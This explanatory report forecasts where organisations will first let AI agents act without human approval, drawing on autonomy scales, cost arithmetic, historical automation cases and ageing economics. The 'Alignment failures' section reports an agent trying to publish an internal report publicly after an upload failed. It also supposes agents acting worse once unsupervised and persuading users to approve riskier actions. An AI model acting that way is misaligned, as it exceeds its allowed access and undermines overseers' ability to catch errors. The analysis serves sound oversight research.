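# Where AI agents will first be trusted with consequential decisions, and why

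## What counts as letting an AI agent decide

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act as well as answer, for example by running code, sending messages, making payments or steering a vehicle. The cautious way to use one is to require prior approval, meaning a person must agree to a decision before it takes effect. Some organisations have begun to drop that step. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that since August 2026 the company's coding agent, on its Pro, Max and Team subscriptions, by default no longer asks the user to approve each command. Instead, an automated checker reviews the commands, blocks those it rates as dangerous and lets the rest run. Banks, hospitals, ministries and armies face the same choice over decisions with more at stake, and they will not all make it at the same time. The first places to drop prior approval will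 also be the first where an AI system pursuing the wrong goal can act on it without a person's agreement.

Any forecast of where AI agents will first be trusted depends on what counts as an agent. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, note that computer scientists have used the word in disparate ways since the 1970s and that the leading companies still stress different things. OpenAI's definition emphasizes independence ("systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf"), while Anthropic's emphasizes models that "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) offers a more workable definition, a software system that contains one or more AI models and takes actions in the environment where it operates. By that definition, a model that gives an official a fraud score to read is not an agent,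 but the whole system becomes one if the score is connected to the payment system so that a high score stops somebody's benefit.

A decision is consequential if getting it wrong would seriously harm someone or be hard to undo. Lawmakers tend to define the term by subject instead. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers decisions about a consumer's access to education, jobs, housing, finance, insurance, health care and essential public services, but excludes fraud prevention, money-laundering controls and cybersecurity. Such a list is easier to enforce, but it fits the present question badly. A bank's fraud system that wrongly freezes an account can leave a family without rent money, and an agent that deletes a company's customer database can do serious harm without making a decision about any consumer. Harm is the better criterion, though it is vaguer and people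 will disagree about borderline cases.

Autonomy, which is easy to confuse with capability, is how far a system is permitted to act without a person's involvement. *Separating Capability from Permission*, by Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil (2026), compares AI agents to employees, who may be able to do a task alone and still need a signature first. Under the paper's procedure, reviewers first rate what the agent can do, which sets a ceiling on its permission level. They then choose a level at or below that ceiling, based on the possible impact of the agent's actions, whether anyone could reverse them and who would be accountable. The team applied this to one of ExxonMobil's own data-engineering agents, which rated high on capability, and deliberately gave it a lower level of permission.

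### Five levels of autonomy

Feng and colleagues rank agents by the role left to the user. Their example keeps the agent's model and tools fixed and uses a single request, to describe how generative AI has affected the American economy. Paying a small firm's bills is a more everyday example.

| Level | The user's role | What the user still does | Example: paying a small firm's bills |
|---|---|---|---|
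| 1 | Operator | Plans and runs the work, and calls on the agent for help | The agent fills in the payment form; the bookkeeper checks it and presses send |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any point | The agent handles the regular suppliers while the bookkeeper does the odd cases, each in view of the other |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives direction and preferences, but may be unable to take over directly | The agent works through the month's bills and asks which supplier can wait |
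| 4 | Approver | Steps in when the agent is stuck, needs a password or reaches an action that requires sign-off | The agent pays everything, but stops for a yes on any bill above $5,000 |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the log and can switch the agent off | The agent pays everything; the bookkeeper looks at the log on Fridays |

The software could be identical in all five rows, which is why Feng and colleagues call autonomy a design decision. They see few good reasons to build at level 5, because small errors can compound over many steps with nobody to stop them. They make exceptions for sealed test environments and for tasks so complex that a person's intervention would make the result worse. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of deployed agents, later drew on level 2 of the scale in its criteria for inclusion.

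However, the scale has a limitation for predicting where agents will be trusted first, because it ranks an agent as a whole, while firms grant permission for particular decisions. Suppose the firm in the table raises its sign-off limit from $5,000 to $500,000. The agent stays at level 4 because the bookkeeper is still formally the approver, but the firm has handed over nearly every payment. Level 3 has a problem too, since an agent that often consults its user may still do something irreversible between consultations.

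### A test for granted autonomy

An organisation has granted an AI agent autonomy over a kind of decision when three conditions all hold: the agent's decisions take effect without prior approval, mistakes in them would be serious or hard to undo, and whoever is accountable for them has made it regular practice to let them take effect this way.

Prior approval requires a person's agreement, so vetting by a second AI system does not count, however good that system is. (Feng and colleagues allow a "user" to be another AI agent, which is sensible for software design but unhelpful here.) After-the-fact review does not count either, because decisions take effect at once and a person checks some or all of them later. The scale in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) draws the same line. At one level, an agent can proceed with a consequential action only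 after the required approval, and at the next it can execute such actions by itself within set bounds.

Careless approval is harder to classify. A clerk who clicks yes four hundred times a day without reading is still formally an approver. Colorado's legislators addressed a related problem by defining "meaningful human review" as review by a trained person who has the authority to overrule the system, looks at the primary evidence and does not simply default to the machine's output. That standard is too demanding for a test of who has granted autonomy, because outsiders can rarely see how carefully anybody reads. It is simpler to count formal approval as approval and treat its quality as a separate quantity, as in the arithmetic below.

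The requirement about errors excludes much ordinary automation. Zheng and colleagues contrast a coding agent that commits changes to a version-controlled repository, where an engineer can restore the earlier version, with an agent that sends control commands to an industrial chemical process, where nobody can restore the earlier state. An agent that reorders printer paper meets the approval requirement but not this one. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) scores the code that runs an agent on a similar pair of attributes, the impact the agent's actions can have and the oversight over them.

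An agent's decisions count only if they are part of regular practice and someone with responsibility chose the arrangement. This excludes demonstrations and cases where an engineer switches off the safety prompts against company policy. A deployment is licensed if an outside regulator had to permit the system before it could act, and self-authorised if the organisation using it decided alone. Licensed deployments leave a public record and self-authorised ones often do not, so licensed deployments are likely to be overrepresented in the public evidence.

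Claude Code is a hard case because whether it counts as granted autonomy depends on who uses it and how. The new default drops approval, but little can go badly wrong for a hobbyist whose files all sit on one laptop. Use at a company meets the whole test if engineers run the agent with access to live customer data and managers have left the default in place. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

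Being first to start is also different from being first at scale. A city that licenses ten driverless vans has started. Agents have reached scale when they routinely make a large share of all decisions of a given kind. The distinction matters most for predicting where failures will appear, because rare failures are unlikely to show up at low volume. If an agent does something seriously unintended once in a million decisions, a pilot of 10,000 decisions has about a 1 percent chance of including even one case, while a bank that runs ten million decisions a year should expect around ten. The first visible failures may therefore come from a late adopter with high volume rather than a careful early one.

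### When prior approval stops paying

The simplest reason to give up approval is that it costs money. Let e be the rate of harmful errors, r the share of those a reviewer catches, and H the harm one error does. A review is then worth e × r × H on average, and it is worth doing only if that exceeds its cost in wages and delay. This calculation doesn't show how organisations actually behave.

Suppose an agent makes one harmful error in 10,000 decisions, each error does $50,000 of harm, and a review costs $1, or two minutes of a clerk's time at $30 an hour. Without review, errors cost $5 per decision on average. A reviewer who catches 90 percent of them saves $4.50 per decision, so the review is worth its cost. A reviewer who catches 15 percent saves only $0.75, and the firm would do better to let the agent act alone. Review breaks even at a catch rate of 20 percent. Both catch rates are plausible,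 since Anthropic measured 13.6 percent for paid human testers and 89 percent for its automated checker.

If the checker costs almost nothing and removes 89 percent of the errors before a person sees them, the remaining errors cost about $0.55 per decision. A human reviewer who catches nine in ten of those saves only about $0.50 per decision but costs $1. Better automated checks therefore weaken the case for human approval, even where the humans are good at it.

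If the organisation bears only a fifth of the harm, and customers or bystanders bear the rest, the good review is still worth $4.50 to everyone together but only $0.90 to the organisation that pays for it. The organisation drops it and saves ten cents per decision, at a cost to other people of $3.60. American negligence law has a similar formula for this situation. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor, Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner's liability depends on whether the burden of a precaution is smaller than the probability of injury multiplied by its gravity. His formula includes the whole injury, whereas a firm that does not expect anyone to sue counts only its own part.

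An older version of this rule appears in Sheridan and Parasuraman's *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (2000), which compared people and machines by expected value and counted false alarms as well as misses. The short formula omits false alarms, so it overstates the value of a reviewer who blocks many sound decisions. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives the same break-even condition for automated document reading in terms of the error that remains after review. This version shows that reviewers who introduce enough mistakes of their own can make review a net loss, however little it costs.

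Where reviewers are scarce, a review may cost far more than the reviewer's pay because it delays other work. In the model in *Queue & AI* (2026), each extra minute a reviewer spends on one draft makes every other task in the queue wait, and below a certain level of risk the best policy is to let the draft through unread.

H is a weak point in the formula because it is an average. An average of $50,000 can describe a steady run of $50,000 losses or a long quiet period followed by a catastrophe. No organisation has good data on the second pattern, so the result is only a rough estimate.

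Four conditions follow for where prior approval is likely to disappear soonest:

- Labour is costly or scarce. At the poor reviewer's 15 percent catch rate, approval stops paying once the clerk's wage passes $22.50 an hour, so the same agent might get autonomy in Zurich and a human minder in Manila.
- The law permits it. Where a statute requires a person's approval, the sum is beside the point unless the firm is willing to break the law.
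- People see errors quickly and can undo them. This lowers H, and it also makes after-the-fact review a reasonable substitute.
- Somebody else bears the harm. Liability rules decide much of this. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that Colorado's new law, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a court delays it, divides liability for unlawful discrimination between developer and deployer by relative fault.

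The conditions can conflict. Easily reversed errors make autonomy low-risk for everyone, whereas harm that falls on outsiders makes it low-risk only for the organisation. Both can lead to the same outcome, but the second is more worrying. The list omits the agent's error rate, e, because it depends mainly on the system and the task. Firms in many countries can buy the same models, so e probably explains differences between sectors better than differences between countries.

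### Alignment failures

An alignment failure occurs when an AI system pursues something that the people responsible for it did not intend. Anthropic reports an example from inside the company. When Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. An automated checker blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do next.

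Claude seems to have kept trying to upload the report even though its users took for granted that it should stay inside the company. It would have been a plain mistake if Claude had saved the file to the wrong internal folder, and an attack if an outsider had planted an instruction in a web page telling it to leak the file. We can't be sure which description fits, because Claude may have misjudged who could see the site, and Anthropic's account is too short to settle it. Many real incidents will be uncertain in the same way. On its alignment research blog, Anthropic (2026) separates "harmful compliance", where a model follows a harmful request, from "agentic misalignment", where it pursues motives of its own, and only the latter is an alignment failure in the sense used here.

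Alignment failures also distort the break-even calculation because they are not random errors. An agent might act well while a person approves every step but worse once approval ends, so a supervised trial would underestimate e. Thousands of firms may run the same model, so one unintended tendency can produce errors in all of them in the same week. r can also fall. Feng and colleagues raise the possibility that a misaligned agent could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve riskier actions, so that the approval step catches fewer errors over time.

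## Earlier machines that were allowed to act without approval

The four conditions in the previous section come from arithmetic. One way to check them is against machines that people have already allowed to act alone. Long before today's AI agents, hospitals, airlines, armies, lenders and stockbrokers let machines make certain decisions without a person's approval. Those machines were much simpler, but their decisions could kill people or ruin them.

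### When a person would be too late

An implantable defibrillator is a battery-powered device that surgeons place under the skin and wire to the heart. It delivers an electric shock when it detects a lethal rhythm such as ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers and stops pumping. *The initial case at The Cleveland Clinic Foundation* (King-Rankine, Maloney and colleagues, 1985) describes an early model that fired only if the heart was beating too fast and the electrical signal had also lost the flat stretches that separate normal beats. The first shock came 10 to 30 seconds after the rhythm began, and up to three more followed if it failed. About two-thirds of people who die suddenly in this way are outside a hospital at the time, so there is usually nobody available to approve a shock.

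Michel Mirowski's team in Baltimore began work on an implantable defibrillator in 1969. By 1972 they had a prototype that stopped fibrillation in 9 of 11 patients during heart surgery, according to Leong, Arnold and Whinnett (2024), in *Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Tachycardia Therapies*. Critics accused Mirowski of building "a bomb inside the body", according to *Michel Mirowski, MD* in Heart Rhythm. Chaikhouni (2010), in *The Magnificent Century of Cardiothoracic Surgery Part 8*, quotes a more serious objection from Bernard Lown, a leading authority on defibrillation. Lown argued in 1972 that the rare patient with frequent attacks was better off being treated by doctors in a coronary care unit. The first patient received the device in February 1980, and the US Food and Drug Administration approved it in 1985, 13 years after the prototype.

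Doctors at first offered the implantable defibrillator only to people who had survived at least two cardiac arrests, and later relaxed that to one. They could also switch it off with a magnet. Within those limits, they tolerated a lot of mistakes. *Long-Term Complications Related to Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices* summarises a 1996 study in which 18 percent of 1,544 patients received at least one unnecessary shock within five years, and a more recent trial still found about 15 percent. The device didn't need to be nearly perfect, because an unnecessary shock hurts and the patient notices it immediately, but a missed arrest is usually fatal. Leong and colleagues report that three trials, taken together, showed 28 percent fewer deaths with the device than with drugs.

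Air-defence systems were allowed to act without approval for a similar reason. A ballistic missile may leave the crew only seconds to respond, so the American Patriot system, in service since the 1980s, can track an incoming missile, classify it and fire at it without an operator. No outside regulator had to approve this, so there was no long wait like Mirowski's. The army set the limits itself. Crews could choose a mode in which a person ordered each launch, and commanders set rules on what the system could engage.

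### How airliners got permission to land themselves

In fog, pilots can't see the runway well enough to land. An automatic landing system takes over the last part of the descent, including the flare, when the aircraft raises its nose just before touchdown. *Blind Faith* (Ferrier, 2024) describes a 1950 demonstration by the Blind Landing Experimental Unit, a British government research team. *Blind Landing* (Charnley, 1959), by the unit's superintendent, reported that the system landed much better than pilots did by hand in good visibility, and that the remaining problem for civil use was safety and reliability.

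Britain's Air Registration Board wanted fewer than one fatal accident per ten million automatic landings, according to Lumsden in *Autoland Development for the VC10*. Nobody could test that directly, because 95 percent confidence would require about 30 million landings without a fatal accident, so engineers relied on redundancy. If each of two control channels fails once in about 3,000 landings, and the failures are independent, both fail together about once in ten million landings.

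The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American aviation, required backup systems to have "no common failure modes". Two copies of one AI model that check each other's work would fail this requirement, because they are likely to make the same mistakes.

British regulators approved automatic landing in stages. *Ear‐to‐ground* (1965), a notice in an aviation journal, reports that they approved an automatic flare for the Trident airliner on 3 June 1965, and that 80 passengers flew into Heathrow with it a week later. The pilot still steered. In early 1971, Trident captains had to see the runway from at least 100 feet up so that they could monitor the landing, according to *The Advance Towards Category Three Automatic Landings* (1971). Approval for landings in thicker fog followed in May 1972, according to *Trident autoland*, a thread on a pilots' forum. That was 22 years after the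 first demonstration, although engineers spent much of that time building the redundancy that the early system lacked.

American regulators were more cautious. Ferrier writes that the FAA worked on a rival design, in which a screen showed the outline of the runway and the pilot kept control, and continued this work even after a three-month trial convinced it that the British system was safe. When the FAA did give permission, it set a probation period. Under its *Criteria for Approval of Category IIIa Landing Weather Minima* (1971), an airline could at first land automatically when visibility along the runway was at least 1,000 feet. After at least six months and 100 successful landings with each aircraft type, it could apply to go down to 700 feet. Crews filled in a form for every attempt, including abandoned ones. The 1973 version of the criteria added a year of monthly reliability reports.

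The 1971 criteria also required the crew to abandon the landing if a required system failed above a set height of no more than 100 feet. Below that height, the remaining system could finish the landing, and the regulator let manufacturers suppress some fault warnings in those last few seconds to avoid confusing the pilots.

Since 2020 the FAA has certified systems that land small aircraft when the pilot can't. The first use in a real emergency was in December 2025, when a system landed a twin-engined Beechcraft near Denver after the cabin lost pressure.

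### When people were only slower or more expensive

American mortgage lenders had staff who could assess loan applications, but not enough of them when interest rates fell and many borrowers wanted to refinance. Freddie Mac, a government-sponsored company that buys home loans from lenders, piloted software called Loan Prospector in 1994 and released it the following year. Its sister company, Fannie Mae, released a rival program, Desktop Underwriter, at about the same time.

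*Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption* (Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, 2025) describes how Loan Prospector rated most ordinary loans either "accept" or "caution". A "caution" sent the file to a human underwriter, so the software could approve a loan by itself but couldn't reject one. This protected applicants from mistaken refusals by the software but did nothing to prevent too much lending.

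Lenders needed no regulator's licence for any of this, and adoption was fast. By 2002 about two-thirds of American home mortgages went through automated systems, according to Credit Slips' *Automated Underwriting* (2006). The systems saved staff time, and they could also reduce a lender's risk. Feldman (1996), in *Mortgage Automation Threat*, noted that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac waived some of the financial commitments they normally required of lenders if Fannie Mae's or Freddie Mac's own software had assessed the loan. A lender could therefore carry less risk by leaving the decision to that software.

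Stock trading followed a similar path, even less formally. Trading algorithms decide what to buy or sell, when and at what price, and firms adopted them because a slower trader gets a worse price. Thomas Peterffy, an early computer trader, has said that in 1987 a Nasdaq official objected to a computer wired directly into the exchange's terminal and insisted that orders come through the keyboard, so Peterffy's team built a machine to type them. Binding limits came much later. In 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a rule that made brokers use software to check orders before they reached an exchange, since a person could not have kept up.

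### How long it took to notice and to stop

On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. A technician had copied new trading software to only seven of its eight servers, and the eighth still held an old routine. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails about an error, but nobody acted on them. The old routine then began sending orders without registering that earlier ones had already gone through. Staff saw within minutes that something was wrong but didn't know what. They removed the new software from the seven correctly updated servers, which set off the old routine there as well.

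In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, a battery classified a British Tornado as an enemy missile. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide and ordered the launch, killing both airmen. The crew had formally approved the launch, and their mistake looks like automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. Ten days later, another battery mistook a US Navy Hornet for a ballistic missile and killed its pilot. That battery was in automatic mode, so an order to make the launchers ready was enough to let it fire.

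Everyone knew of the Tornado's loss within hours, but that did not prevent the second loss. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later pointed to the volume of air traffic. With about 60 Patriot units and 41,000 coalition sorties, batteries may have had millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare error was likely to occur.

Australia's automated welfare debts, which the press called Robodebt, lasted much longer. From 2016 the government's software took a person's annual income from tax office records, spread it evenly over the year and compared it with what that person had reported every two weeks. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and then properly claimed benefits for the other six would appear to have earned A$1,000 every two weeks all year. The software issued a notice, and the recipient had to prove it wrong. The new system sent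 out about 20,000 notices a week, while officials had previously checked about that many mismatches a year.

People began to complain within months, and by early 2017 a tribunal had found that one of these debts had no legal basis. The government continued until November 2019, by which time it had unlawfully demanded about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people. It took three years to stop collecting other people's money, compared with the 45 minutes Knight's managers took to stop losing their own firm's.

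Some harm is hard to see because each decision looks fine on its own. Early automatic landings were sometimes hard, and Ferrier reports that in the 1970s inspectors found fatigue cracks in the wings of some Tridents, which the airline then scrapped. Mortgage software may have done similar harm more slowly. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan compared lenders that adopted Loan Prospector, which used new statistical rules, with lenders that adopted Desktop Underwriter, which at first mostly automated the old rules. A lender's choice depended largely on which company it already sold loans to, so the comparison comes close to a natural experiment. Loan Prospector increased lending at high multiples of income by about 10 percent. House prices rose faster where its early users had more of the market, and prices moved more closely together in places whose lenders shared a system.

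McDonald et al. (1997), in *Desktop Underwriter*, reported that Fannie Mae aimed to cut the time a loan took from eight weeks to five days. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan found that automation saved only about four days on average. Lenders had bought the software to work faster, but it had a larger effect on how much people borrowed.

### Working machines that people turned down

BOAC, Britain's long-haul airline, fitted automatic landing to its VC10 airliners in the 1960s, and by 1969 was measuring the system's errors at 150 feet in inches. Despite this accuracy, Lumsden explains, the system failed because it kept disconnecting when nothing serious was wrong, which ruled it out for the thickest fog, and because engineers took too long to find out whether each repair had worked. BOAC also flew mostly to places where fog was rare. In 1973 its successor, British Airways, decided to remove the system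 from the VC10s, while the Tridents, which served foggy European cities, kept theirs.

Driverless metros opened in Kobe in 1981 and Lille in 1983, and they have run well ever since. Yet in 2018 UITP, the international association of public transport operators, counted only about 1,000 kilometres of fully automated metro, roughly 7 percent of the world's total. Trains on London's Victoria line have driven themselves between stations since 1968 but still have a person in the cab.

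Safety explains little of this. Converting an old line requires new signals, and often new trains and platform doors, and the work has to be done while passengers are still using the line. Unions oppose cutting drivers' jobs. The saving is also small because each driver carries so many people. If a driver costs $60 an hour and the train carries 500 passengers, that is 12 cents per passenger for an hour's ride. Cities that build a new line avoid most of the conversion cost, and many now run it without drivers from the start.

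### The four conditions against the record

| Machine | Were people costly or scarce? | Did the law permit it? | Were errors quick to see and undo? | Did others bear the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defibrillator | Nobody present in time | After trials, in 1985 | Seen at once, not undone | No, the patient did |
| Automatic landing | No, the pilots stayed | In stages, 1965 to 1972 | Crashes yes, wear no; neither undone | Partly, the crew shared it |
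| Patriot | Too slow | The army decided | Seen in hours, not undone | Yes |
| Mortgage software | Yes | Lenders decided | No | Partly, loan buyers did |
| Trading algorithms | Too slow | Firms decided | Seen in minutes, mostly not undone | Mostly no |
| Welfare debts | Yes | No, it was unlawful | Seen in months, refunded after years | Yes |
| Driverless metro (few adopted) | Seldom enough to matter | Varied by city | Quick to see, not always undone | Partly |

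The law column shows the clearest pattern. For the two machines that needed an outside regulator's permission, the wait after a working prototype was 13 and 22 years. Where the organisation could decide for itself, there was little or no wait. The regulated machines were also physically dangerous and harder to build, so regulation can't explain the whole delay.

The table isn't a fair test of reversibility, because it includes only machines whose decisions were serious or hard to undo. Seven cases are also too few to separate four overlapping conditions. The selection probably leans towards disasters too, because those are what people remember. Patriot, Knight and Robodebt were all self-authorised, but there must be many self-authorised systems that worked without trouble and whose history nobody wrote.

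The bigger difficulty is that each machine did one narrow task. A regulator could ask for 100 good landings because one landing is much like another, but an AI agent's next task may be of a kind it has never met, so 100 good days are weak evidence that it will do that task well. Also, none of the failures was clearly an alignment failure. Knight's was an ordinary mistake, the Patriot misclassified aircraft, and Robodebt did what officials had designed it to do. None of these machines could hide what it was doing, so an agent that pursues a goal of its own may take longer to detect than the times given above.

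The list also seems to be missing a condition about speed. The defibrillator, the Patriot and the trading algorithm were all allowed to act without approval because a person would have responded too late. In the break-even formula, a reviewer who responds too late catches nothing, so approval is worthless at any wage. Cheap labour should therefore do little to delay autonomy in fast work such as blocking a cyberattack or a fraudulent payment.

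## Studies of ageing, labour costs and automation

The seven machines in the previous section are too few to show whether organisations automate sooner where workers are expensive or hard to find. Economists have tested this on much larger samples of countries, factories and farms. They have mostly studied industrial robots, because manufacturers report their sales and customs offices record imports and exports. If a shortage of workers pushes firms towards robots, it might push them towards AI agents too, and ageing countries such as Japan, Germany and South Korea would then be good candidates to give agents autonomy early. The evidence about robots is fairly strong, but whether it applies to AI agents is much less clear.

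### How ageing could lead to robots

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021), in *Demographics and Automation*, explain the link between ageing and automation using a model with two groups of workers. People up to about 55, whom they call middle-aged, do production work that takes strength and dexterity. Older people do support work, such as clerical or sales jobs. Real careers don't divide this neatly, but American census data show the ratio of blue-collar jobs to office and service jobs falling sharply after about 50.

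Production consists of many separate tasks, and for each one a firm compares the cost of a worker with the cost of a machine. If a production worker earns W an hour and makes A units in that time, labour costs W/A per unit. The firm automates the task if a suitable machine exists and costs less than W/A per unit. If the machine costs more, the firm doesn't buy it, however well it works.

Suppose a town has 700 middle-aged workers and 300 older ones. A welder earns $25 an hour and finishes 10 frames, so each frame costs $2.50 in labour. A robot could weld a frame for $3, so the factory doesn't buy one. Twenty years later the town has 600 middle-aged workers and 400 older ones. Employers now compete for fewer welders, and the wage rises. Once it passes $30 an hour, the robot is cheaper. If the wage would otherwise have reached $32, the robot saves 20 cents a frame. A better-run plant, where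 welders finish 15 frames an hour, wouldn't switch until the wage passed $45.

Ageing has a second, slower effect in the model. Companies that design machines earn more when the workers those machines replace are expensive, so they put more effort into automating tasks that no machine could do before. They also sell these machines abroad. Acemoglu and Restrepo report that factories worldwide installed about 381,000 robots in 2017, more than 80 percent of them from Germany and Japan. A country with a young population can therefore buy machines that were developed partly because other countries are ageing.

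Ageing makes welders scarce and older workers more plentiful, so in the model the wage for support work falls. This matters a lot for AI agents but little for robots.

### What the robot data show

To test the model, Acemoglu and Restrepo compared how much the number of robots per thousand industrial workers grew in 60 countries between 1993 and 2014 with how fast each country was ageing. They measured ageing as the change between 1990 and 2025 in the ratio of people aged 56 and over to people aged 21 to 55. They included the forecast years because a robot lasts about 12 years, so a firm that buys one has to consider the workers it will be able to hire later.

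Comparing ageing and robot adoption across countries could mislead, because a country with a booming, highly automated industry may attract young immigrants and so stay younger. To avoid this, Acemoglu and Restrepo predicted each country's ageing from its birth rates between 1950 and 1984. Future robot adoption did not influence how many children people chose to have in 1955, for example, so birth rates should affect robot adoption only through the age of the population. Economists call such a variable an instrument.

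Ageing alone accounted for about 35 percent of the differences between countries in robot adoption. A country that aged 10 percentage points more than another added about 1.6 more robots per thousand workers, compared with an average increase of about 3 over the whole period. Germany was ageing roughly 20 points faster than the United States, which explains about half the gap in robot adoption between them. Estimates that used birth rates were slightly larger than those that did not.

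The details also fit the model. Ageing countries imported more robots, automatic welding machines and numerically controlled machine tools, but not more computers, vending machines or laundry machines. The effect was strongest in industries that relied on middle-aged workers. A ten-point increase in ageing was associated with 0.25 extra robots per thousand workers each year in chemicals, plastics and pharmaceuticals, but only 0.05 in textiles. In the United States, robots reduced wages and employment most among people aged 35 to 54 and had no measurable effect on people over 65.

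Some of the evidence is weaker. South Korea was both the fastest-ageing country in the sample and the fastest to adopt robots, and the effect shrinks but doesn't disappear in some of the checks designed to reduce the country's influence. Within the United States, Acemoglu and Restrepo looked for firms that install and program robots in 722 local labour markets. When they used past birth rates as an instrument for ageing, a ten-point increase in ageing raised the chance of finding such a firm by about 6 points, from an average of 20 percent. A direct comparison gives only about 1.5 points. Young people moving to towns with good jobs could explain the difference, but the American result still depends heavily on the instrument.

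The main comparison leaves out Japan because its industry changed what it counted as a robot in 2000, and the figures from before and after don't match. The 35 percent therefore does not include Japan, the country people most often cite as proof that ageing leads to robots.

### Where the robots are

Robot density is the number of industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees. According to the International Federation of Robotics, a trade body, South Korea had 1,220 in 2024, Singapore 818, Germany 449 and Japan 446. The United States was eighth with 307, and the world average was 132.

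These rankings reflect more than ageing. South Korea has large electronics and car industries, which use more robots than most, and Singapore has so few manufacturing workers that a modest number of robots gives it a high density. The ranking also depends on how well governments count workers. A year earlier, for example, the federation had ranked China third in the world, ahead of Germany and Japan, with 470 robots per 10,000 employees. After the federation switched to updated employment data from China's statistics bureau, China's figure for 2024 was 166, which placed it 22nd.

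China's reported robot density fell because the federation changed its calculation, not because China had fewer robots. In 2024 China had about 2 million robots, roughly 4.5 times as many as Japan, and installed 54 percent of the world's new ones. The federation says density that year was 17 percent higher than in 2023 on the new basis, which implies about 142 for 2023 instead of 470. The earlier calculation must have used fewer than a third as many workers. A forecast made in 2024 using robot density would have ranked China among the countries most inclined to automate, and the same forecast a year later would have ranked it behind Slovenia.

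The number of robot installations is probably a better measure than density of how much experience Chinese firms have with automation, though density better measures how much of the work machines do. Experience may matter more for AI agents, because a few large, experienced firms can let agents make many decisions autonomously even if most of the country's factories have no robots.

### Firms in older countries

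Robots are only one kind of automation, and national totals can't show which firms adopt it. Nguyen (2026) studied individual firms in *Aging Economies and AI Adoption*, an International Monetary Fund working paper. Between 2022 and 2025, the World Bank asked 89,380 firms in 144 countries to describe, in their own words, any recent improvement in how they worked. Nguyen used Anthropic's model Claude to sort the answers, and it classified 1,656 firms, or 1.9 percent, as having adopted AI, automation or robots. Nguyen also sorted 50 answers by hand as a check and agreed with Claude on 90 percent of them.

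Nguyen measured ageing by the old-age dependency ratio, the number of people aged 65 and over per 100 people of working age. A ratio 10 points higher was associated with an adoption rate about 0.6 percentage points higher, after controlling for national income, internet use, and firm size and sector. The difference is small in absolute terms but equals about a third of the average adoption rate of 1.9 percent.

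People who were 40 in 2000 turned 65 in 2025, so Nguyen could predict each country's dependency ratio from its population by age in 2000. The prediction applies the same worldwide survival rates to every country, so later economic events could not have influenced it. With this prediction as an instrument, the estimated effect of 10 points is about 0.9 percentage points, compared with 0.7 from the same statistical method without it. Nguyen acknowledges that a country's age structure in 2000 may still reflect its schools and institutions, which could encourage automation for reasons other than ageing.

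The effect was strongest among firms with at least 100 workers, and it was clear in manufacturing but not in services. When Nguyen weighted the answers to represent all formal firms in each country, the effect became too small to distinguish from zero. Nguyen attributes this to the greater influence the weights give to small firms, which respond less to ageing. This is plausible, and it suggests that ageing mainly affects large firms that can spread the cost of new equipment over a lot of output.

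Only 221 firms, or 0.2 percent, explicitly mentioned AI or machine learning. Service firms were more common than manufacturers among them, whereas manufacturers were more common in the broader group. Ageing was still associated with higher adoption, but the evidence was weaker, with fewer than two firms per country across about 140 countries. The larger share of service firms does not show that ageing pushes them towards AI, since they might also mention AI more often than manufacturers in young countries.

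The results for the study's 27 rich countries are a bigger problem, because the estimated effect was smaller than in poorer countries and its margin of error was larger than the estimate itself. Rich countries all have fairly old populations, so the effect of ageing is hard to estimate by comparing them. The data are consistent with no effect in rich countries, but also with an effect as large as in middle-income ones. People most often expect ageing to speed up AI in rich countries, and the study leaves that expectation largely untested.

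The two studies also differ on which kind of ageing matters. When Acemoglu and Restrepo included a dependency ratio alongside their own measure, the ratio explained nothing more. In their data, the mix of ages within the workforce mattered, not the number of pensioners it had to support. Nguyen's paper can't separate the two. If Acemoglu and Restrepo are right, the old-age dependency ratio is a rough proxy for a shortage of factory workers and may be a poor guide to shortages elsewhere.

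### When workers suddenly become scarce

Ageing is slow, and many other things change along with it. Cause and effect are easier to separate when the supply of workers changes suddenly, as it did on American farms when the bracero programme ended on 31 December 1964. The programme had let Mexican men work legally in the United States since 1942, and by its later years it supplied almost half a million seasonal farm workers a year. The government ended it hoping that farmers would have to hire more Americans and pay them better.

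Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2017), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, collected archival records of where these workers had been. They had made up about a third of seasonal farm labour on average in six states, including California and Texas, while other states had few or none. Neither farm wages nor the employment of American farm workers rose faster in the states that lost the most workers, as would have been expected if the policy had worked as intended.

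Farmers had bought machines instead. Tomato harvesters that roughly doubled the output of each worker had been on sale since the late 1950s, but few growers wanted one while they could hire braceros. California's growers adopted them very quickly once the programme ended. Adoption did not jump in Ohio, which had hardly used braceros. Cotton and sugar beet farms in the affected states also mechanised faster.

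No comparable machine existed for asparagus, strawberries, lettuce, celery or pickling cucumbers. Farmers in the affected states grew less of these crops, and production stayed lower for years. The shortage of workers therefore led to automation only where someone had already built a machine that worked.

Machines can spread with little or no rise in wages, even though in the model higher wages make them worth buying. If a machine is already almost as cheap as a worker, wages have little room to rise before firms buy the machine instead. In the example of the welders, factories had no reason to pay much more than $30 an hour once a robot could do the work for the same money. Anyone who looked only at wages could therefore miss the shortage.

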